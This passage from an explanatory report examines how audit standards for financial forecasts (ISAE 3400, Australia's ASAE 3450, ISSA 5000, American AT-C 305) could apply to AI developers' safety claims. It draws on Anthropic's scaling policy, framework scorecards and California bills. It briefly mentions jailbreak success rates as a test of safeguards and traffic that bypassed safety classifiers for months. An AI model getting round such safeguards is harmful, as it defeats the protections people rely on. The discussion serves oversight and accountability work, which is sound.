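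Suppose the company needs sales of £2.25 million to keep up its loan repayments. Of these changes, only losing the chain would leave it short, so the auditor should seek more evidence about the contract than about the price list. But changing one assumption at a time can miss the risk of two failing together. In a weak market, existing customers might buy no more than last year and the company might be unable to raise its price. Sales would then be 11,000 × £200 = £2.2 million, which is too low even with the chain's orders.

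If part of the forecast period has already passed, the auditor considers how thoroughly to check the actual results for that part. The auditor must also obtain a letter in which management confirms how it intends the figures to be used, that its list of significant assumptions is complete, and that it is responsible for the information. The letter is weak evidence that the list is complete, but it requires someone in the company to state whether it is.

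### Disclosure

Readers cannot judge a forecast without knowing its assumptions. The auditor therefore considers whether the notes disclose the assumptions adequately and label each as a best estimate or hypothetical. If an important assumption is highly uncertain, the notes must explain the uncertainty and how sensitive the results are to it. The trailer company should tell the bank that the chain can cancel with 60 days' notice and that losing the whole order would cost £208,000 in sales.

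The company must also disclose the date it prepared the forecast. Management must confirm that its assumptions are appropriate on that date, even if it collected the information behind them earlier. The company must explain any change in accounting policy since its last accounts.

If a company gives its results as a range, it must clearly indicate how it chose the points in the range, and the choice must not be biased or misleading. This rule would also be useful for safety claims. In Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel biological or chemical weapons, the highest figure was 400 times the lowest, and an auditor would want to know the basis for both.

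### What the auditor's report says

If the auditor finds no serious problem, the report on the trailer company's forecast might include this passage, adapted from the model wording in ISAE 3400:

> We have examined the evidence for the assumptions in Note 1, and nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe they are not a reasonable basis for the sales forecast. In our opinion, management has properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions and presented it in accordance with the company's accounting framework. Actual sales are likely to differ from the forecast, because events often do not occur as expected, and the difference may be material.

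The auditor gives only negative assurance on the assumptions, a conclusion in the form "nothing has come to our attention", because the evidence for them is limited. IFAC's standard, ISAE 3400, describes this evidence as "generally future oriented and, therefore, speculative in nature". Even a signed contract is only evidence of what the parties intended when they signed. ISAE 3400 calls the result a "moderate" level of assurance, an older term that corresponds roughly to limited assurance today. The standard does not forbid positive assurance on the assumptions if the evidence is good enough, and American accountants routinely give it when they examine a forecast.

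The auditor gives a positive opinion on whether the forecast follows from the assumptions. The auditor can check this because they already have both the assumptions and the calculations. The opinion can be correct even if every assumption turns out to be wrong.

The auditor gives no opinion on whether the company will achieve the forecast. ISAE 3400 states that the auditor is not in a position to do so, and it requires a warning in the report that the forecast may not be achieved. If the forecast is a range, the auditor also warns that there is no assurance the results will fall within it. For a projection, the auditor adds warnings that it uses hypothetical assumptions, that it may not be suitable for purposes other than the intended one, and that the results are likely to differ from it even if the hypothetical events happen.

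Suppose the chain cancels in March, before buying any trailers, and the company sells £2,184,000 worth in the year. The forecast was wrong, but the auditor's report may still have been right. The contract was real in January, the notes disclosed the notice period, and the calculations were correct. The report would be harder to defend if the chain had sent its cancellation letter before the auditor signed, and the auditor had never asked to see recent correspondence. Assessing the auditor's work means looking at what the auditor knew or could have discovered by the date of the report.

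### When the auditor finds a problem

If a company's disclosure is inadequate, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion, or withdraw. The trailer company's disclosure could be inadequate if it refused to mention that the chain can cancel.

If a significant assumption does not provide a reasonable basis for the figures, the auditor must either give an adverse opinion or withdraw. Suppose the company had no contract with the chain, only a friendly conversation at a trade fair, but still included the 1,000 trailers as a best estimate. ISAE 3400 does not allow the auditor to accept the forecast "except for" that assumption. The standard gives no reason, but a plausible one is that the final figure depends on every significant assumption, so endorsing the rest of the calculation would be misleading.

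An auditor who cannot carry out a necessary procedure must either withdraw or disclaim an opinion. For example, the company might refuse to show the auditor its contract with the chain because the terms are confidential. An auditor who disclaims must describe what was missing.

An auditor can withdraw in every case, but an adverse opinion warns readers, whereas withdrawal leaves them no report. People who never knew about the engagement will not notice that it ended. If an AI developer hired an auditor privately, the auditor could withdraw over an unreasonable assumption without the public learning why. A requirement to announce the appointment and any withdrawal would reduce this problem.

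### Australia's three elements

Australian auditors have a more explicit version of the method. *ASAE 3450 Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2022), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, divides prospective financial information into three elements and specifies the levels of assurance an auditor may give on each. It applies to engagements that began on or after 15 December 2022 and replaced a 2012 version that had the same elements.

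| Element | What the auditor concludes on | Permitted assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Whether they provide reasonable grounds for the forecast | Limited |
| Basis of preparation | Whether the forecast follows from the assumptions and the stated accounting basis | Limited or reasonable |
| The forecast itself | Whether it is unreasonable as a whole | Limited |

Before the work begins, the company must agree that it understands and accepts the type of assurance it will receive on each element of the forecast. That would make it harder for management to treat an opinion on the arithmetic as an endorsement of the whole.

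The Australian standard is stricter than ISAE 3400 about assumptions because it does not allow positive assurance on them. The AUASB says an auditor cannot give any assurance on whether the assumptions are reasonable, but may be able to give limited assurance on whether they provide reasonable grounds for the forecast. It defines reasonable grounds as a sufficient objective foundation. In the trailer example, the auditor could find that the signed contract is an objective foundation for including 1,000 trailers without judging whether the chain will buy them.

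The Australian auditor gives a separate conclusion on the forecast as a whole, which an ISAE 3400 report does not include. This conclusion is useful because a forecast can be unreasonable even when each assumption has some support. To reach it, the auditor considers the length of the forecast period, the volatility of the business, the accuracy of earlier forecasts and the evidence on the other elements. For the trailer company, the three years of growing shortfalls would matter most. A high risk that results will differ significantly from the forecast may also cast doubt on the assumptions themselves. The auditor still expressly disclaims responsibility for whether the company achieves the forecast.

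Auditors give no assurance on hypothetical assumptions, because by their nature there is not enough evidence to support them. Projections that contain material hypothetical assumptions may appear only in non-public documents, so a company could not put one in a prospectus. A company also cannot avoid this restriction by calling a guess its best estimate. If an assumption lacks supporting evidence and the auditor decides that it has no reasonable grounds, the auditor must treat it as hypothetical and work out the consequences for the engagement and the report.

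In Australia, a limited assurance report ordinarily describes the auditor's procedures in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does. It may also be appropriate to list procedures that the auditor skipped but would have carried out for reasonable assurance. For the trailer company, readers might learn that the auditor read the contract but did not contact the chain.

### Forward-looking information in sustainability reports

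Companies now also publish predictions about matters other than money, such as targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and plans for adapting to a warmer climate. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISAE 3000, has produced a separate standard for assurance on sustainability reports, available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The standard applies to reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may use it earlier. It covers sustainability information in any form, including words, so in this respect it fits AI safety claims more closely than ISAE 3400 does.

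ISSA 5000 allows either limited or reasonable assurance on forward-looking information. For limited assurance, the auditor evaluates whether management has applied the reporting criteria properly, whether its methods are appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes from the previous period are justified. The auditor must also consider whether other procedures are necessary. These requirements do not specifically tell the auditor to evaluate management's assumptions.

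For reasonable assurance, the auditor again evaluates whether management has applied the criteria properly and must then do at least one of the following:

- test how management developed the information, including whether its method, assumptions and data are appropriate;
- make an independent estimate, as a single figure or a range, and compare management's figure with it;
- obtain evidence from events up to the date of the auditor's report.

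An independent range may include only amounts that are supported by enough evidence and that the auditor considers reasonable. For the trailer company, an auditor might arrive at a range of £2.15 million to £2.4 million. The forecast of £2,392,000 would be inside that range but close to the top.

Under ISSA 5000, the auditor must also consider whether management's judgments, taken together, are signs of bias, even if each is reasonable by itself, as a figure near the favourable end of a range may be. Bias intended to mislead is fraud. Management must also state in writing whether it believes its significant assumptions are appropriate. ISAE 3400 requires a letter in which management confirms that the list of assumptions is complete, but management does not have to state that it believes in them.

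ISSA 5000 offers reasonable assurance on predictions, which the older standard treated more cautiously, but much of this difference comes from what the auditor's conclusion covers. Under ISSA 5000, the auditor concludes on whether the sustainability information is free from material misstatement under the reporting criteria. The foreword to ACCA and CA ANZ's *A case study* (2026), a guide to the standard from two accountancy bodies, explains that assurance on forward-looking information concerns its preparation and disclosure, "not [...] whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". A company could therefore receive reasonable assurance on its disclosure of a net-zero target and then miss the target.

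An auditor who tests management's assumptions under ISSA 5000 has to evaluate whether they are appropriate, and the result supports a positive opinion. The older ISAE 3400 normally keeps the assumptions out of the positive opinion, which lets readers see that the assumptions are the weaker part. An ISSA 5000 report can combine limited and reasonable assurance, but the standard does not divide each prediction into elements as the Australian standard does.

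ACCA and CA ANZ rank information from most to least certain, starting with historical information, then estimates of past or present conditions, then forward-looking information. For example, a factory that didn't measure last year's emissions directly may estimate them, but those emissions have already occurred. As uncertainty increases, the auditor spends less effort verifying outcomes and more assessing assumptions, methods and disclosures. ACCA and CA ANZ also warn of an "expectation gap", because users may mistake a target for a guarantee. ACCA says experience with ISSA 5000 in this area is still limited, so it is too early to know how auditors will use the option of reasonable assurance.

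The IAASB also published guidance in 2021 on applying ISAE 3000 to "extended external reporting", its term for reports that go beyond the financial statements, such as sustainability reports. The guidance includes a chapter on future-oriented information. It is non-authoritative, so it helps auditors apply the existing requirements but adds no new ones.

### Whether ISAE 3400 is being revised

No revision of ISAE 3400 appears to be under way. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, does not list one. The closest item is a new project to gather information about assurance on other specific subjects, for which the plan's only example is the digital tagging of company reports. The board will use the results to decide whether to write new standards or take other action.

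AI safety claims might fit under such a heading, but the work plan does not mention them. The IAASB also intends to examine whether these engagements are close enough to general-purpose external reporting to fall within its remit. A company's public risk report might qualify more easily than a confidential assessment for a regulator. The board has begun to consult on its priorities for 2028 to 2031 with a *Joint Stakeholder Survey*, where people outside the profession can ask for a standard on non-financial predictions. For now, an auditor of safety claims would have to work under ISAE 3000 and adapt the procedures for financial forecasts.

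## What "reasonable", "sufficient" and "acceptable" are measured against

The auditor of the trailer company's forecast could compare it with an accounting framework that other people had written, but an auditor of the claim "our safeguards are sufficient" has no such framework. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to accept work only if there are suitable criteria to measure the claim against. If the criteria aren't suitable and the client can't supply better ones, the auditor must decline unless a law requires the engagement. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting the work must consider withdrawing, and must modify the opinion if they continue.

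According to the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor can't make up for unsuitable criteria by offering less assurance. If nobody has specified what would make safeguards insufficient, readers learn very little from an auditor's statement that nothing suggests they are.

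### The five qualities of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out "vague descriptions of expectations". The bare words "sufficient" and "acceptably low" fail at once. It is more instructive to try the five qualities on definitions that a conscientious developer might write, such as these invented ones:

- Safeguards are sufficient if hired testers get past them in fewer than 1% of attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon.
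- Risk is acceptably low if the company puts the chance that its models cause a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per year.

Both are more specific than what developers publish. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The testers' success rate would help an insurer worried about amateurs misusing the model. It would be less useful to a government worried that foreign spies might steal the model's weights and strip out the safeguards. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is relevant to nearly everyone, if someone can estimate it.

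Criteria are complete if a statement that follows them leaves out nothing likely to affect the users' decisions. The 1% rule leaves out how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule also leaves out anyone the safeguards don't cover, such as the contractors whose traffic bypassed Anthropic's classifiers for eleven months. The risk rule is incomplete if the company adds up only the dangers it has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on whether they commit to looking for unknown dangers, and nine scored zero.

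Reliability means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. A developer could probably make the 1% rule reliable by specifying the testers' skills, tools and time, and what counts as a success. The risk rule is much harder to make reliable. With a range as wide as Anthropic's for novel biological and chemical weapons, two honest experts could easily put the risk on opposite sides of 1 in 10,000, even though the rule gives an exact threshold.

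Neutral criteria are free from bias. If the developer chose 1% after its testers had scored 0.8%, it would have fitted the rule to the result. An auditor would want evidence that the developer set the figure before testing and that nobody dropped the attack methods that worked best. The risk rule is open to bias because the people making the estimate work for the company that wants to release the model.

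Finally, the intended users must be able to understand the information. Most people can understand "testers succeeded in 0.8% of attempts", though they may need reminding that repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Five developers who each ran a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for ten years would together create a risk of about 1 in 200, even though the annual figure sounds negligible. Readers also can't tell from the word "acceptable" who accepted the risk.

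ISAE 3000 leaves the relative importance of the five qualities to the auditor's judgment. With some work, the 1% rule could be suitable, at least for a narrow claim about misuse by outsiders, but the risk rule probably could not, because it is unreliable. The auditor may then accept the part that has suitable criteria and state that the opinion doesn't cover the rest. For example, a report might cover the testers' success rate but not the overall risk. The auditor should also ask why the developer wants to leave the rest out.

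The users must also be able to see the criteria, but publishing the full list of test questions and attack methods for safeguards could help attackers. ISAE 3000 permits criteria that only the intended users can see, as long as the report warns other readers. A government or an insurer could receive the complete test specification while the public receives a summary, but the public would have less reason to rely on the opinion.

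### Compliance, process and outcome

An auditor might give an opinion on three things: compliance (whether the developer did what its framework says), process (whether the developer reached its judgment in a sound way), and outcome (whether the judgment is right). Much of the confusion about auditing safety claims comes from conflating these.

Suppose a framework says that a committee must review all test results before declaring a model's risk acceptable. To check compliance, the auditor reads the minutes and finds that the committee met and had the results. To check the process, the auditor asks whether the members had time to read the results, whether anyone argued the opposite case, and whether the people who made the estimates stood to gain from the release. A ten-minute meeting might comply with the framework and still be a poor way to decide. To check the outcome, the auditor must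 judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the minutes are almost no help with that.

A good result against one standard does not guarantee a good result against another. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the delay had allowed its teams to improve the tests. If so, the company got better evidence by breaking its own rule. A developer can also follow every step of a framework that is too weak for its current models.

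Each kind of opinion needs its own criteria. For compliance, the framework can supply them if its wording is precise enough. For process, an auditor could borrow criteria from other fields, such as requiring that the company record dissent or that someone independent of the model's developers check the estimates. ISAE 3000 allows opinions on process, and gives the example of a statement that a company's internal controls operated effectively under a named set of criteria. For outcomes, someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk, and hardly any developer has done so.

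### Reviewing compliance with vague commitments

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) covers only compliance. It leaves out what it calls adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. It also uses the word "review" instead of "audit", partly because audits usually provide more assurance.

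The paper describes three ways to test a developer against its framework. The one that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, for instance as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily compare the grades with the published text, but the grade for a vague commitment depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets it.

The second method turns each commitment into a concrete objective and then into controls, which are specific policies or measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In the paper's example, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. This objective has five controls: two staff members assigned to monitor the safety case, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests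 a random selection of the controls for each objective.

The third method grades the maturity of a process on a five-level scale. If a company has committed to forecasting when models will reach a threshold, it is at the lowest level when it does little or no forecasting. At the third level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the forecasts to make decisions about preparedness. At the top level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs. For predictive claims, though, it has an advantage over the other methods, because a company can earn a higher grade for accurate forecasts.

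Controls are the most practical of the three, but they replace the original commitment with something narrower. All five controls in the example could be in place while the safety case was badly out of date, perhaps because the people at the quarterly review missed a new attack. The developer, or a firm it hires, writes the controls. If that firm then carried out the review, it would be checking its own work, which the accountants' ethics code lists as a threat to independence.

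For commitments that are too vague to test, Homewood and colleagues mainly recommend rewriting them. Anthropic's policy said at the time that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and the paper suggests stating what would trigger a consultation. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures to evolve substantially. The paper recommends naming the sources the company will rely on for new information, how it will choose measures and who will implement them. In the meantime, reviewers can list the commitments that need clarifying, or report that they cannot determine whether the company complied. The second option resembles a disclaimer limited to one commitment, and it is better than finding the company compliant on a generous reading, because the paper warns that some commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour, which would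 reduce a review to box-ticking.

The paper describes packages of increasing ambition. In the minimalist one, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes and grades the framework as written, and the company announces that a review took place. The comprehensive package adds technical experts, access to logs and models, a detailed set of controls and a published summary. Homewood and colleagues consider the minimalist package and an intermediate one feasible for leading developers. The minimalist package may be a sensible first step inside a company, but it is a poor public signal because a developer could truthfully announce an independent review of commitments that were almost impossible to break.

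### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and their grading gives a rough idea of how much an auditor could test. They divided their 65 criteria among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary ones. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

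The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The paper calculates that a company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median.

A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes deciding how much risk to tolerate. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, auditors cannot assemble criteria for "acceptable risk" by combining the best passages of current frameworks.

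The most specific passages define how severe an event must be. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company says how probable such an event would have to be for the company to stop. An auditor could use the definitions to decide whether an event counts as severe, but not whether a 1% chance of it is acceptable.

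The scores measure what companies have written, so a framework can score well by stating a threshold clearly even if the threshold is far too high. Most of the graders worked at SaferAI, an organisation that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, so they were not entirely independent. G42 came third with 24%. The paper discloses the connection and gives the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

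G42 scored 90% on external audits because it had committed to annual outside checks of its compliance and to seeking expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic, whose yearly review covered only procedure and not the effectiveness of its safeguards, scored 75%.

### What Anthropic's policy now promises

That grade was for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Version 3.4 keeps the limit on the yearly review, but Anthropic also plans a broader external review for some of its risk reports. The reviewers are to assess whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, which covers process. They are also to state where they disagree with its main claims, which covers outcome. They may publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality.

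The external review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not properly assess the report. The reviewers have no set criteria for judging whether an argument is strong enough, and they don't have to reach an overall verdict. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether the risk assessment is adequate. Under ISAE 3000, the review would count as expert commentary, which can be very informative, rather than as an assurance conclusion.

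Anthropic's standard for training and deploying models has also changed. In version 2.2, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". That promise now depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

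This is probably a more candid account of how the company makes decisions, but it is no easier to audit. The old promise depended on an undefined level of risk, while the new one depends on weighing risks against benefits, for which the policy gives no common scale. An auditor can at least check the procedure. For example, the board and the trust must both approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create.

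### Developers who write their own criteria

One objection to auditing a developer against its own framework is that the developer can always make sure it passes. It can set a low standard, word it so loosely that nothing violates it, or change it when a model is about to fail.

Some recent history supports the objection. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly through the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and later replaced this with "historical rates". Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for evaluations by three days, then extended the interval to six months. It disclosed the lapse along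 with the change and gave the plausible reason that tight deadlines lead to rushed tests. Even so, an auditor who applied the new rule to the old evaluations would have found no missed deadline.

Disclosed criteria can still be audited, wherever they came from. ISAE 3000 allows a company to design criteria for a single engagement. It also allows for different criteria giving different answers: one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Readers who can see the criteria can decide whether the standard is too low. Developers also sometimes fail to meet their own commitments. Anthropic found several lapses when it reviewed its first year, and Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) despite a commitment to share its evaluation results.

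The reply works only for specific commitments. If a developer promises to test every three months, an auditor can tell when a test is three days late. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides for itself what is appropriate, disclosure achieves little, because readers can't see what standard it used. Commitments that depend on competitors are also hard to check. Several companies measure their risk relative to other developers' models, and an auditor with access to only one company could not fully verify the comparison.

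ISAE 3000 has some protections against self-serving criteria. Criteria that a company designs for its own engagement are unsuitable if they make the resulting statement or the audit report misleading. Under the standard, it is also desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes, but this is weak protection when the engaging party is the developer. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped choose the criteria, so an auditor could reasonably ask an insurer or a government body to comment on them before testing begins.

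An auditor could also insist on fixing the criteria before anyone sees the results, name the version of the framework in the opinion, and list any changes since the previous version. The auditor would then be concluding that the safeguards met a particular standard the developer chose, not that they are sufficient, and readers would have to judge that standard for themselves.

In the long term, it would be better for someone other than the developer to write the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate, and that standard-setters and auditors might do so voluntarily until governments act. Those bodies would have the same difficulty defining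 acceptable risk, but they would gain less than the developer from a lenient definition.

### "Reasonable" in California law

Legislators have tried to write AI safety standards without specifying an acceptable level of risk. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

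Both conditions have to hold, so a sincere belief that the risk is low doesn't protect a developer who had no reasonable basis for it. But a developer whose well-founded prediction turns out to be wrong hasn't broken this rule, much as an auditor's report on a forecast can be sound even if the company misses the forecast. The exception is therefore closer to a test of process than of outcome. It can't serve as an audit criterion by itself, because a court would decide what was reasonable after the event, based on the facts of the case.

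SB 53 is more definite about what counts as a catastrophe. Its definition covers certain kinds of incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently, for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic covers the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. The sentence "catastrophic risk from our models is low" could therefore be true under the policy's definition but false under the law's, so an auditor would have to state which one the opinion uses.

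An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows that the noun after "reasonable" can matter a lot. The version before the legislature in July 2024 required developers of the largest models to have a safety protocol that would provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Amendments in August replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

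"Reasonable assurance" in the bill described how much confidence the developer's own protocol had to provide about the result, not an auditor's opinion. "Reasonable care" comes from negligence law and concerns conduct, specifically whether the developer was as careful as a reasonable person would have been in its position. The difference would have mattered most where the science is weak. A developer might take every precaution a careful company would take and still be unable to give reasonable assurance, because nobody yet knows how to test for a particular danger. That developer would have been in breach under the July wording but probably not under the August wording.

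The final text listed considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They included the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None was to be conclusive. That caution was especially wise for the comparison with other developers, because the median framework scores 18%, so a company can match its peers and still do badly.

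The amended bill would also have required yearly independent audits of compliance, starting in 2026. Auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which is a legal question that courts normally settle. American accountants are already barred from giving assurance on another question of this kind, whether a company is solvent.

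## Whether an auditor can give more than limited assurance on assumptions

American standards have accountants state positively whether the assumptions behind a forecast are a reasonable basis for it, although they ban opinions on solvency. Auditors who follow ISAE 3400 normally report only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the assumptions are not a reasonable basis, and Australian auditors may not go further. The disagreement matters for AI because a claim such as "the model will stay below the threshold until our next report" depends on assumptions about what people will do with the model. If auditors can never give more than limited assurance on assumptions, better access and more testing will not let them give a stronger opinion on such claims.

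### The argument against a positive opinion

The argument has two explicit premises and one that people usually leave unstated:

- Premise 1: Evidence about the future is speculative.
- Premise 2: An auditor may give a positive opinion only if the evidence makes it unlikely that the opinion is wrong.
- Premise 3 (unstated): Speculative evidence can't make error that unlikely.
- Conclusion: An auditor can give at most limited assurance on an assumption about the future.

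In *41 WATERS Kaplan*, a thread on an exam-tutoring forum, a student (Artem, 2022) asked why a model answer allowed only limited assurance on a forecast when ISAE 3400 seems to permit more. The tutor, Kim Smith, replied that prospective information can only ever receive limited assurance, because the auditor relies on procedures like review and inquiry. Smith conceded that reasonable assurance on the assumptions might be possible, but thought it highly unlikely, partly because different levels of assurance in one report would confuse readers. A forum reply has no authority, but Australia's standard-setter also goes no further than limited assurance.

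Premise 1 is only partly true. AICPA's *General Guidance Regarding Prospective Financial Information* (2017) describes assumptions as a mixture of available information and judgment, in which both history and management's intentions play a part. History is not speculative. The trailer company's auditor can read the contract with the chain of shops, ask the chain to confirm it and find out how often the chain has cancelled similar contracts. Whether the chain will buy the trailers this time is still speculative.

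Premise 2 is true because it restates the definition of reasonable assurance. American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review. The Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' association, wrote that an examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements (CAQ 2022). A positive American opinion on a forecast is therefore meant to give as much assurance as an audit opinion on financial statements.

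Premise 3 is the weak one, and ISAE 3400 does not support it. The standard rules out an opinion on whether the company will achieve the forecast. For the assumptions, IFAC writes only that it "may be difficult" to obtain enough evidence for a positive opinion. The usual negative wording therefore reflects the evidence auditors normally find, and does not rule out a positive opinion when the evidence is stronger.

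Limited assurance is also poorly suited to speculative evidence. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), by two AICPA staff members and a consultant, explains that a review requires the same kind of evidence as an examination, but less of it. If the best available evidence about an assumption is too poor for a positive opinion, collecting less of it will not help.

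An auditor may write "nothing has come to our attention" for two reasons. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has usually agreed to do less work. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor may have done everything possible and run out of evidence. Readers of an opinion on an AI safety claim would need to know which reason applies, because paying for more work could increase the assurance only in the first case.

Australian practice also undermines Smith's point about procedures. Even for limited assurance, AUASB requires considerably more than inquiry. The auditor must obtain appropriate evidence for every material assumption, consider whether the company can achieve it, and perform or review a sensitivity analysis. An Australian auditor and an American one could therefore do much the same work on a forecast and describe their findings in different words. The Australian wording is still useful as a warning to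 readers, but it doesn't show that the American opinion lacks support. Smith's worry about mixed levels of assurance is also weak in Australia, where the standard already allows them in one report.

### American opinions on forecasts

The AICPA first issued a standard for forecasts in 1985. An updated version remains in the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. For other engagements, accountants follow the AICPA's current standard, AT-C 305, which took effect in May 2017.

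Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 301*, the accountant evaluates the support for the assumptions and the preparation and presentation of the forecast. If the accountant finds no problems, the opinion states that "the underlying assumptions provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast". The report also warns that actual results may differ from the forecast and says that the accountant has no responsibility to update the report for later events.

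The model reports illustrate what "reasonable basis" excludes. In one, a company forecasts that its income from federal defence contracts will continue at the current level. The contracts expire in March, the company has not signed or begun negotiating new ones, and the government has already hired another supplier. The accountant gives an adverse opinion. In another, 23% of a company's forecast net income comes from its share in a second company, which has not prepared a forecast of its own. The accountant can't find suitable support for the figure and disclaims an opinion. An auditor of an AI developer would be in a similar position if the developer's safety claim depended on security at a cloud provider that refused to answer questions.

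Like ISAE 3400, the American standard prohibits an opinion that accepts a forecast "except for" an unreasonable assumption. ISAE 3400 gives no reason for this rule, but the American standard explains that the parts of a forecast are so interrelated that readers would find such an opinion hard to interpret.

American accountants can't review a forecast. The PCAOB allows them to perform three services on forecasts that third parties will use: an examination, agreed-upon procedures, and a compilation, in which the accountant helps assemble the forecast but gives no assurance. *AT-C 305 Prospective Financial Information*, a chapter in a Wiley guide for practitioners, likewise describes the AICPA's current standard as covering examinations and agreed-upon procedures. AT-C 210, the AICPA's standard for reviews, expressly prohibits a review of prospective financial information.

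International auditors normally give limited assurance on assumptions, but American accountants must either gather enough evidence for a positive opinion or give no assurance. A plausible reason is that a review consists mainly of inquiries and comparisons of figures. For a forecast, the accountant would largely be asking managers whether they believed their own assumptions, and the accountant's name would give the answers more credibility than they deserved.

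The current revision of the American standards seems likely to keep the positive opinion. AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed SSAE Amendments to SSAEs 18–19, 21* (2026), published in March, would amend the section on forecasts, but Journal of Accountancy describes the changes to specialised sections like this one as conforming amendments that add no new requirements.

American accountants handle uncertainty mainly by accepting a wider range of answers. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, its general standard for this kind of work, states that forecasts have a wider range of reasonable estimates than hard data such as the past return on an investment portfolio. The accountant considers that range when judging whether a misstatement is material. For the trailer company, sales of £2.3 million and £2.35 million might both be reasonable forecasts, and an auditor could be highly confident that each had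 a reasonable basis.

This approach is not useful when the range is too wide. Anthropic's range for the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons is 400-fold. Even if an auditor were certain that every figure in that range was reasonable, this would tell a government very little about whether to allow a release.

### Estimates inside ordinary audits

A stronger reply to the argument for "no" is that auditors already give reasonable assurance on accounts that rely on many predictions. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much of its lending will not be repaid. Suppose it has lent £1 billion, expects to lose 2% and reports a profit of £30 million after allowing for those losses. If the right figure were 3%, it would have to allow for another £10 million, which would cut its profit by a third. Its auditor must still give a positive opinion on the accounts, modify that opinion or decline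 to give one.

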